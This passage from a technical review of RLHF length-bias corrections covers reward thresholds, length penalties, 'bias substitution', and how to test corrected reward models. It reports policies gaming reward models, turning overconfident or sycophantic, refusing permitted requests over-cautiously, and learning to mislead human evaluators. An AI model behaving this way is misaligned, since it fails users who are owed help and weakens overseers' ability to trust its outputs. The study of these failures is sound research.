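Here $v$ is the critic's score, $b$ is the length curve and $\tau$ is the threshold. Li and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.5215, so that the share of 512 sample responses above it equalled the share that were correct. The resulting rule matched the answer checker on 93.4% of the 512 responses.

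A response with a debiased score of 0.80 already gets the full reward, so changing its length to reach 0.90 does not increase the reward. Changing length raises it only if the score moves past the threshold. The critic scores most correct solutions near 1 and most incorrect ones near 0, so relatively few responses are close enough to the threshold for a change in length to affect their reward.

In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value, even though the subtracted curve was stronger than in any earlier run. Their peak accuracies averaged 25.7%, close to the 25.0% that ordinary PPO reached with every answer checked. That is well below the 29.2% peak of the run without a threshold, but these policies didn't collapse afterwards.

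The threshold has to be combined with debiasing. With a fixed threshold and no length curve, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. The full method also drifted slightly. At the start, the share of responses it rewarded was at most 1 point above the share that were correct, but by step 300 the gap was about 5 points. The policy was finding more incorrect solutions that scored above the threshold.

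This remedy would be hard to use with a reward model for open-ended questions. Setting the curve and the threshold requires correctness labels, which most requests to an assistant don't have. Preference scores also aren't comparable across prompts, so a single threshold could be easy to reach on one question and impossible on another. Once an answer is above the threshold, improving it further doesn't increase the reward.

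### Length penalties that are always on

Developers of reasoning models often add a length penalty, because these models can write thousands of tokens before answering. The main reward is usually an automatic check of the answer, which has no length bias to correct. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from the penalty, or from how training responds to it.

The danger is clearest when the penalty applies whether or not the answer is right. In an invented example, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.0001. On a hard problem, the model succeeds 10% of the time if it reasons for 5,000 tokens and never if it stops after 100. Its average reward is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$ if it reasons and −0.01 if it stops early. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may end its response early in this way, to limit the penalty instead of solving the problem.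 Problems need different amounts of reasoning, so there may be no single penalty that suits them all.

If the penalty applies only to correct answers, reasoning earns $0.1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.05$ and giving up earns nothing, so the attempt is worthwhile again. The title of a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues, *Shorten after you're right*, expresses this rule. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues, penalises length only on correct answers, or switches the penalty off if accuracy in a training batch drops.

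Restricting the length penalty to correct answers may not be enough. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) examines the standard formula, which gives a reward of $1 - \gamma|y|$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reports that combining correctness and brevity in this way often lowers performance. It attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem.

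Other methods adjust the penalty during training. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises it while accuracy is maintained and lowers it when responses become too short. This cut response length by more than half on several maths benchmarks, with comparable accuracy. A fixed penalty gave a worse trade-off between length and accuracy and could make training collapse.

*DLER* (2025) attributes the accuracy lost in earlier attempts to poor optimisation rather than to the length penalty itself. It uses one of the crudest penalties, which gives no reward to any response over a fixed length. Li and colleagues' records offer some evidence that optimisation matters. Training became unstable in 23 of their 29 runs that made several updates per batch of responses, but in only 8 of the 45 that made one. These runs differed in other ways too, and stable training didn't prevent the drift in length described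 above. *DLER* also proposes a version whose length limit depends on the difficulty of the question, so the choice of penalty still seems to matter even with better optimisation.

Full decorrelation can introduce a similar penalty into a preference reward even if no one intended it. The reward $q - 0.6\,\ell$ penalises length in every response, good or bad. In reasoning tasks, a developer can monitor accuracy and relax the penalty if accuracy falls. Open-ended requests usually have no such check during training, and the reward model's own score cannot serve as one because that score is in doubt.

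## How correcting one feature can shift the policy on another

The features of a response vary together, so correcting a reward model for length can also change how confident or agreeable a policy sounds. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where correcting one spurious feature shifts the optimised policy on another without raising the true reward. Unlike over-optimisation, substitution is defined by comparing a corrected reward with an uncorrected one under the same KL penalty, so it can occur even when optimisation is moderate.

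### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policy under the original reward with the optimal policy under the corrected reward, using the same reference policy and the same $\beta$ for both. The classification depends on how the average true reward differs between the two policies, and on whether they also differ in the average of any spurious feature that the correction did not target.

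| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side shift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

This classification excludes changes in the targeted feature. A correction that made answers a third shorter and changed nothing else would count as having no effect, even though many readers would welcome the shorter answers.

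The classification also depends on which features someone has listed. A feature counts as spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Length often does give further information, because a longer answer can be more complete. So if a correction for flattery made a policy write longer answers, the definition might not count the change. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition misses some cases for this reason.

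In another respect the definition is broad, because it counts a change in either direction. In the earlier example with a squared length term, the correction fitted to data of average length lowered both confidence and quality, which Lamparth and colleagues classify as harmful substitution. But the responses had become both shorter and less confident, so the policy was hardly exploiting confidence instead of length. The correction fitted to shorter responses raised both confidence and quality, which counts as success with a side shift.

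### Length, confidence and quality

A simpler example shows how a correction for length can make a policy more confident. Suppose the reward adds up length, confidence and quality,

$$r = \ell + c + q$$

and only quality matters to users. In the reference policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The negative correlation is plausible, since Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models qualify and elaborate more when they are unsure.

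As in the earlier two-variable example, each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and optimisation shifts its average by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 4$, each term of the reward makes its own contribution to each average:

| Source of the shift | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for length | +0.250 | −0.125 | +0.075 |
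| Reward for confidence | −0.125 | +0.250 | 0 |
| Reward for quality | +0.075 | 0 | +0.250 |
| Total with the original reward | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Total without the reward for length | −0.050 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Removing the length term deletes the first row. Average confidence doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, and quality falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so the outcome is harmful substitution.

The correction leaves the reward's weight on confidence at 1. It removes the reward for length, which had favoured longer answers. Those answers tended to be less confident, so the reward for length had offset half of the direct reward for confidence. The correction would raise average confidence by the same 0.125 even if the reward model gave confidence no weight. It is therefore only loosely true in this case that the correction redirects optimisation pressure onto confidence, as Lamparth and colleagues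 say.

The rise in confidence doesn't cause the fall in quality either, because the two are uncorrelated. Quality falls because longer answers were better on average, and it would fall just as far if length and confidence were unrelated. The outcome would then count as overcorrection. Changing only the two correlations with length produces every outcome in the classification:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
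|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.075 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.125 | +0.075 | Success with a side shift |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | 0 | Neutral substitution |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.075 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The reward and the correction are the same in every row, and only the reference policy's responses differ. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that evaluation on fixed data cannot distinguish these outcomes.

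As in the two-variable example, some of the quality loss in the harmful case comes from weaker optimisation, because the correction reduces the variance of the reward from 2.6 to 2. Lowering $\beta$ until the corrected policy is as far from the reference as the original policy was raises quality from 0.25 to 0.285, which recovers nearly half the loss. It also raises average confidence to 0.285, so the side shift gets larger.

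### A length penalty that left a policy overconfident

To look for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalise hedging. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed. Each run lasted 600 updates on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt and $\beta = 0.02$.

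The researchers then tested the policies on new questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the policy only had to answer with a letter. TriviaQA asks factual questions without options, and the policy had to give one answer and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer matched the correct one. To measure sycophancy, the researchers questioned the policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

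| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
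| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The row below it gives the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

The stronger penalty shortened responses by 34 tokens compared with no penalty. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15, and both changes were statistically significant. Sycophancy showed no clear trend, though the starting model already gave up 65% of its correct answers when questioned, so sycophancy had limited room to increase. With a penalty of 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from noise.

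Training without a penalty left accuracy and calibration about where they started, so the damage comes from adding the penalty, not from RLHF in general. Lowering all the stated probabilities by the same rule could repair only part of that damage. It could reduce the calibration error, but it would not correct any answers or make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

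The stronger penalty made the policy more overconfident, mostly by lowering its accuracy. Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the stronger one. Of the 19 additional points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher stated confidence.

The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 under the stronger penalty, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 under no penalty. Each policy answered 1,000 questions, so sampling error from the questions alone would give a margin of about ±0.03. The rest of the wider interval probably reflects differences between the four training runs, and some policies may have lost far more accuracy than others.

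Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the other spurious feature. If they had used MMLU accuracy instead, the true reward would not have changed and the substitution would be neutral. Neither test measures how well the policies answer open-ended requests like those in UltraFeedback, their training data.

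### Did brevity alone do the damage?

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. Qualifications take up tokens, and the reward model gives answers that contain them lower scores, so the length penalty and the reward model both push the policy to drop them. A rival explanation is that forcing a policy to be brief harms its answers directly, however the reward model scores confidence. Hedges use tokens, so a policy under any length penalty might sound more certain merely because it writes less.

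Some details of the experiment support the rival explanation. The unpenalised policies wrote only 12 tokens more than the starting model, so there was little lengthening to correct. The stronger penalty made responses 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues also set the penalties by hand instead of estimating how strongly the reward depended on length. The stronger penalty may therefore have rewarded brevity instead of only cancelling a bias. However, training responses could not exceed 256 tokens, which may have hidden a stronger tendency to write at length.

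The TriviaQA results are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because the test asks for one answer and a probability, which leaves little text to shorten. A policy that used to recall related facts before answering could still lose accuracy by skipping that step. The stable MMLU score suggests that the policies had not lost their knowledge in general, but MMLU asks for one-letter answers, which are the least likely to suffer when a policy learns to be brief.

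The policy may also have refused more questions. A refusal would save tokens, and the judge would presumably mark it wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but think an increase is unlikely. The rise in average stated confidence somewhat supports their view, since a policy that had started refusing questions would probably state low confidence.

The hedging explanation is also incomplete, because a reward for sounding confident explains why a policy would state a higher probability but not why its best guess would be wrong more often. Neither explanation accounts well for this loss of accuracy, which is the larger effect.

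Several further experiments could separate them:

- Keep the length penalty but remove the reward model's preference for confidence, for example with Fein and colleagues' hedging probe. If accuracy and calibration recover while responses stay at about 170 tokens, the preference for confidence was responsible.
- Train policies to reach 170 tokens without any reward model, using a reward for length alone as Singhal and colleagues did. If the same damage appears, brevity is enough to cause it.
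- Ask the starting model to answer the TriviaQA questions as briefly as the penalised policies do. This requires no training, though an instruction to be brief may not have the same effect as a learned habit.

As another check, Lamparth and colleagues suggest regressing reward-model scores on stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, controlling for length. A positive coefficient would confirm that the policy had an incentive to sound confident, but not that this incentive caused the loss of accuracy.

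The result would count as harmful substitution under either explanation, because the definition depends only on what changed, but the right remedy depends on the explanation. If the reward model's preference for confidence is responsible, correcting that preference too should help. If brevity is responsible, that correction would leave the damage in place, and the developer should weaken the length penalty instead.

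The same reward model has other biases that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, which tested 17 possible biases by rewriting responses without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 features that a strong language model judged to make the response worse, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A length correction would not remove any of these preferences. The audit did not cover expressed confidence, and Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn to exploit a reward model's bias.

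### Over-cautious refusals

Earlier work had found policies exploiting something other than length while under a length penalty. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared length-penalised PPO with their own method, EPPO, which penalises changes in the activity of the network's last layer. They used GPT-4 to compare answers from policies trained from Llama3-8B. The percentages below show how often EPPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

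| EPPO against | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 76% to 7% | 78% to 10% | 68% to 12% | 66% to 13% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69% to 9% | 52% to 18% | 58% to 16% | 46% to 22% |

The length-penalised policy did better against EPPO than the ordinary policy did on all four sets of prompts, which suggests that the penalty helped. But it still lost to EPPO far more often than it won, especially on requests for help.

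According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate of the length-penalised policies still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. They read this as a second case in which the pressure moved to a feature that the penalty did not target. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare their frequency with that of the unpenalised policy. They also name excessive caution, along with redundancy, as something that policies learn under RLHF in general. The policy may have been just as cautious before the penalty, in which case the penalty left an existing second problem unfixed.

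A length penalty could plausibly increase refusals. Refusals are usually short, so the penalty lowers their reward only slightly, and a reward model trained partly on harmlessness may already score them well.

A correction to preference data shifted a reward model more clearly towards refusal. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), as described by Lamparth and colleagues, reweighted preference pairs to make a reward model depend less on style. Accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on one group of harmless requests in RM-Bench, where style favoured the correct answer. The researchers traced this to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Those pairs looked like evidence of a preference for length, so reducing their weight also removed evidence that the model should help. Nobody trained a policy on the new reward, so it isn't known whether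 one would have refused more.

### Shorter replies that side with the user

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues studied this with data from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), who had collected responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. Lamparth and colleagues kept the posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster, and compared the lengths of 14,375 responses from eight language models. Another language model had judged whether each response endorsed what the poster did.

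Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the post and the model (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). Without controlling for the post, the difference was 73.3 characters. Endorsing responses were shorter on average in six of the eight models. This may be because telling people they were wrong usually takes more explanation than agreeing with them. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement even if the reward model did not.

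The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. In answer to a separate request, the models also gave a simple verdict on each post. When the verdict cleared the poster, responses were only 15.0 characters shorter, and the interval included zero. The two measures agreed on 72.1% of responses. The endorsement measure is more relevant here because it describes the same response that the researchers measured for length.

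Other studies differ on whether sycophancy goes with shorter or longer responses. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic and shortened their responses from 877 to 734 characters. But Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that optimising a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy in a reward model also made the other worse. If sycophancy and length rise together, a length penalty might reduce both.

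In their conference abstract, Lamparth and colleagues describe a link that reverses direction when human and AI judges disagree. They don't repeat this claim in the full paper, where neither measure of sycophancy comes from human annotators.

None of this shows that correcting length makes a policy more sycophantic. The Reddit comparison is observational, and the researchers found no clear change in sycophancy when they penalised length in the GRPO run. But that run measured whether the policy gave up correct answers under questioning, which may not predict whether it excuses a user's bad behaviour. Nobody has yet measured how often a length-penalised policy endorses users who are in the wrong.

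### The precedent in image classifiers

Image classifiers can also rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier not to use one shortcut could make it rely more on another. The training method had labels for the first shortcut but not the second. In Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the results, the corrected classifier lost more accuracy than an ordinarily trained one on images without the second shortcut. It lost less on images with neither shortcut, so the correction still helped in the hardest cases.

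Researchers can't yet say in general when correcting one feature will shift the policy on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the effect puzzling and notes that the field has lacked a theory of it. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, lists how shortcuts affect one another as a question for future research. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that the usual tests check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead the model to exploit unknown ones.

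When training stops a classifier from using one cue, the classifier can give more weight to another cue that predicts the same label. This mechanism differs from the counter-pull in the three-feature example. Corrections that retrain the reward model, such as ODIN and length balancing, are closer to the classifier case than subtracting a length term from a finished reward is.

The change in the other weights can be harmless. Take the reward $\ell + c + q$ again, and suppose a developer fits a new reward to its scores by least squares, using only confidence and quality. With a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, the result is

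$$r' = 0.5\,c + 1.3\,q$$

The new weights make up for the missing length term, so confidence and quality have the same covariance with the new reward as with the old one. The optimal policy's average confidence therefore stays at 0.125 and its average quality at 0.325, while average length falls from 0.20 to 0.035. If the correlation were +0.5, the weight on confidence would rise to 1.5, as in the whac-a-mole effect, but the correction would again leave the policy's average confidence unchanged.

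This requires a reward model that can detect quality, and training data in which the features are correlated as they are in the reference policy's responses. Suppose instead that length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5 in the training data and −0.5 in the reference policy's responses. The retrained reward gives confidence a weight of 1.5, and the policy's average confidence rises from its uncorrected level of 0.125 to 0.375, compared with 0.25 when the length term is simply subtracted.

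## Testing a correction on fixed data and on an optimised policy

A developer can test a corrected reward model by using it to score existing responses, or by optimising a policy against it and examining what the policy writes. Scoring existing responses takes minutes and gives the same result every time, so reward-model benchmarks rely on it. Optimising a policy is slower and noisier, but it shows how the corrected reward changes the policy's responses.

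### What the standard benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks test whether a reward model gives the best of several responses the highest score. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs one preferred response with one rejected response for each prompt, covering chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder and uses new human prompts, so reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Outside the ties subset, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

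Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's dependence on style. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes RM-Bench as a test of sensitivity to subtle content changes and robustness to style. RM-Bench therefore reports accuracy separately for easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, normal pairs, where the styles match, and hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the top-ranked reward model scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% on the three. It ranked first with an average of 70.1%, although its accuracy on the hard pairs was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

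A successful correction should narrow the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs. But RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so the gap doesn't measure bias towards confidence or flattery. Its answers also predate any policy optimised against the corrected reward model.

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena instead evaluate what a policy writes. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjust the resulting win rate with a logistic regression. In simplified form, it predicts the judge's choice on prompt $x$ as

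$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\,t(\Delta\ell) + \psi\,d_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's general advantage, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $t$ is a function that limits the effect of very large differences, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. Suppose $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 0.8$, difficulty has no effect, and the policy's longer answers make $t$ equal to 0.75. The policy then wins 55% of the actual comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 40%.

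Like the regressions described earlier, this one does not measure content. If the policy's longer answers contain more useful material, $\phi$ includes some of that material's effect. The adjusted figure can also still change with length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) in which one model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. A correction that shortens answers could therefore raise or lower the adjusted figure by a few points without changing the answers' quality.

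Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to people's votes. It extends the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the language models with terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. This substantially reorders the rankings, and length has the largest estimated effect of the style features. Neither AlpacaEval nor the Arena measures whether a policy has become more confident or more sycophantic.

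### How well accuracy predicts a policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how closely benchmark accuracy tracks the quality of the optimised policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the team trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. For each policy, they treated each of the other reward models in turn as the true reward and measured how far the policy fell short.

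Reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, or 0.67 with a moderate KL penalty. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between a good and a poor reward model, but a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only 37% of the variation in ranks, and reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different policies. Refinements such as adding more responses per prompt improved the correlation by only about 0.05.

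The figures probably overstate how well a benchmark can judge a correction. Wen and colleagues created reward models that varied widely in quality, whereas a correction often barely changes accuracy. Fein and colleagues, for example, report no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2 from their probes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the strongest reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of the trained policies.

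Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained four reward models from Tulu 2, a family of open language models, and used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter starting policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average score, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. This evidence is weak, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. The policies' averages differed by at most 1.2 points, each came from a single run, most of the best policy's gain was on grade-school maths, and PPO used a weaker KL penalty with the larger reward models.

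*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) comes closer to testing a correction because it compares two versions of one reward model. Extra training on contrasting instructions changed the reward model's accuracy on preference tests by at most one point. Human raters still judged the resulting policy's answers useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the original policy. This was also a single run.

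Newer benchmarks may better predict how a reward model performs in use. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with that performance, but that a high score may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic scores, which emphasise a reward model's failures, predict policy performance better than averages do. A correction's score on the hardest subset may therefore be more informative than its overall score.

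A bad policy isn't conclusive evidence against a reward model either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the policy's quality also depends on the training algorithm, the amount of computation and many other settings, and that it isn't clear which matter most. Comparing a corrected and an uncorrected reward under identical settings removes some of this uncertainty.

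### Same fixed data, four different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark limited to fixed data can always identify the effect of a correction. Their construction uses the earlier reward $r = \ell + c + q$, the sum of length, confidence and quality, of which only quality matters to users. The three features are uncorrelated in the fixed data. The correction estimates a weight of 1 for length and subtracts the length term, leaving $c + q$.

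Only the reference policy then changes. In the table below, $\beta$ is 4, and each pair of figures shows the average after optimising the original reward, followed by the average after optimising the corrected one. The correlation here is 0.2, but the proof holds for any positive correlation below 0.5.

| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, before and after | Quality, before and after | Outcome |
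|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.125, 0.250 | Success |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375, 0.250 | 0.125, 0.250 | Success with a side shift |
| C | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.375, 0.250 | 0.300, 0.250 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.375, 0.250 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed data are identical in all four rows, so accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, style-controlled accuracy and the correlation between reward and length are identical too. Adding more features or response pairs to the benchmark wouldn't distinguish the rows, and neither would knowing the true reward of every response in it.

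The corrected policies also have the same average confidence and average quality in every row, so a developer who trained and measured only a corrected policy could not tell the four cases apart either. The cases differ in the policy that the uncorrected reward would have produced, so the test requires both policies.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, not how common they are, so accuracy could still be a fairly good predictor most of the time. It also relies on a mismatch between the fixed data and the reference policy. Such a mismatch is normal for a public benchmark, because its responses come from many other models.

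### What measuring both policies can establish

The second theorem shows that average true reward and the average of each listed spurious feature, measured on both optimised policies, are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The test does not depend on how the developer produced the second policy, so it also covers methods such as R-DPO and SimPO, which change the training loss and have no separate reward score to correct.

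The theorem's most demanding assumption is that someone can measure the true reward. This is realistic for maths problems, but experts may disagree about open-ended answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of mental-health advice in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using a shared rubric. The reliability of their ratings was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and interviews showed that some of the disagreement came from different clinical frameworks rather than carelessness. An average of such ratings would partly reflect which psychiatrists took part.

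The developer also has to list the spurious features, because a test only detects shifts in the features it tracks. A test that tracks length, confidence and sycophancy, for example, won't reveal whether the policy is inventing quotations.

The theorem also requires that no two features measure the same thing and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. Text meets the second condition only roughly, because the range of possible bullet counts, for example, depends on length. A five-word answer can't contain 20 bullet points. The theorem compares averages, so a policy that became more confident on half of its answers and less confident on the other half would appear unchanged.

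### When fixed responses are enough

There is one useful exception. If the fixed responses come from the reference policy itself and $\beta$ is known, a developer can estimate both optimised policies without training either. Following the formula for the optimal policy, the developer can give response $i$ to a prompt the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

and calculate weighted averages of quality, length or anything else. Repeating this with the corrected scores gives the averages for the corrected policy.

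In the earlier example, the scores of five responses of 100 to 500 tokens rose from 1.0 to 2.9. With $\beta = 1$, the weighted average length is 386 tokens under the original scores and 300 under the corrected ones. If the same responses were rated for quality and confidence, we could also calculate how the correction changes the weighted averages of those ratings.

Reweighting works only if the optimised policy mostly produces responses that the reference policy also produces fairly often. When rewards follow a normal distribution, $n$ weighted responses are about as informative as $n\,e^{-2D}$ unweighted ones, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two policies. At a divergence of 0.5, 64 weighted responses are equivalent to about 24 unweighted ones. At a divergence of 2, they are equivalent to about one, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring response. Reweighting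 is therefore least reliable under strong optimisation, when a policy is most likely to find a flaw in the reward.

### The scale of the corrected reward

A correction that shrinks the spread of scores also weakens optimisation at a fixed $\beta$, as in the earlier examples. Ranking accuracy can't detect this, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the rankings unchanged.

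For reference policy C in the table above, the correction reduces the standard deviation of the scores on the fixed data from 1.73 to 1.41. Scaling the corrected scores back up to a standard deviation of 1.73 would raise average quality from 0.250 to 0.306, just above the 0.300 reached without the correction. This would change the outcome from harmful substitution to success with a side shift.

On C's own responses, the spread of the scores falls further, from 2.10 to 1.41, because length is positively correlated with the other two features there. Restoring that spread puts both optimised policies at the same distance from the reference. Average quality is then 0.371 and average confidence is also 0.371, close to its uncorrected value of 0.375, so the correction now appears almost entirely successful.

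Rescaling doesn't fix every correction. For reference policy D, the same adjustment leaves quality at 0.354, still below the uncorrected 0.375, and raises confidence from 0.250 to 0.354. The failure would change from overcorrection to harmful substitution.

The effect of a change in reward scale depends on the optimisation method. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which partly undoes the change, as batch rescaling does in PPO. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of responses, so the scale has no effect. A correction that shrinks the rewards can therefore look good in a best-of-N test and do worse in KL-penalised training simply because the penalty is stronger relative to the reward.

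### A procedure for testing a correction

The following procedure combines Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with the problems of pooled fits and reward scale described above.

1. Decide in advance how to measure true reward and which spurious features to track. The panel should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting is cheap to add because a program can count it.
2. Fit the correction to differences among responses to the same prompt. If possible, fit it a second time on data from another source, such as human choices instead of AI judgments, and test both versions.
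3. Record the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, on the fixed data and on each reference policy's responses.
4. Choose two reference policies from different model families. Optimise each against the original reward and the corrected one, with all other settings unchanged.
5. Repeat with the correction at partial strengths, such as 25%, 50% and 75%.
6. Measure true reward and the whole panel on new prompts, and record how far each policy has moved from its reference.

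Best-of-N takes the least compute of the ways to carry out the optimisation, because the developer can generate 64 responses to each prompt once and reuse them for the original reward, the corrected reward and every partial strength. If the developer samples a response with the weights $w_i$ instead of taking the highest-scoring one, the result comes closer to a KL-penalised policy as the number of responses grows. But any form of selection can only return one of the 64 responses.

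A short GRPO run can test a correction on an optimised policy. Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment updated a small set of added weights in a 3-billion-parameter model and needed only one GPU, so an academic group could run such a test. Repeating each run with several random seeds matters more than training for longer, because their four runs at the strongest penalty probably differed considerably in accuracy. Two reference policies, two rewards and four seeds make 16 runs. Testing three partial strengths of the correction would add 24 more, so it makes sense to try those with best-of-N first.

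Each feature needs a definition before the runs begin. Confidence could mean an assertive tone or the probability a policy states for its answer, and a correction may change one without the other. Similarly, sycophancy could mean abandoning correct answers when questioned or endorsing a user's bad behaviour, which are different measures.

The judge of quality should share as little as possible with the reward. Human approval often supplies both the training signal and the test, so *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns that their failures will be correlated. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using a weak AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39%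 to 65%.

Stronger judges using the same list may not be independent enough. Without the list, Mahmoud and colleagues' judges rated the trained policy above its starting point only on completeness, and below it on factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. People can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) found that training raised approval from time-pressed human evaluators but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The test should therefore include questions with checkable answers, even if most of the policy's work will be open-ended.

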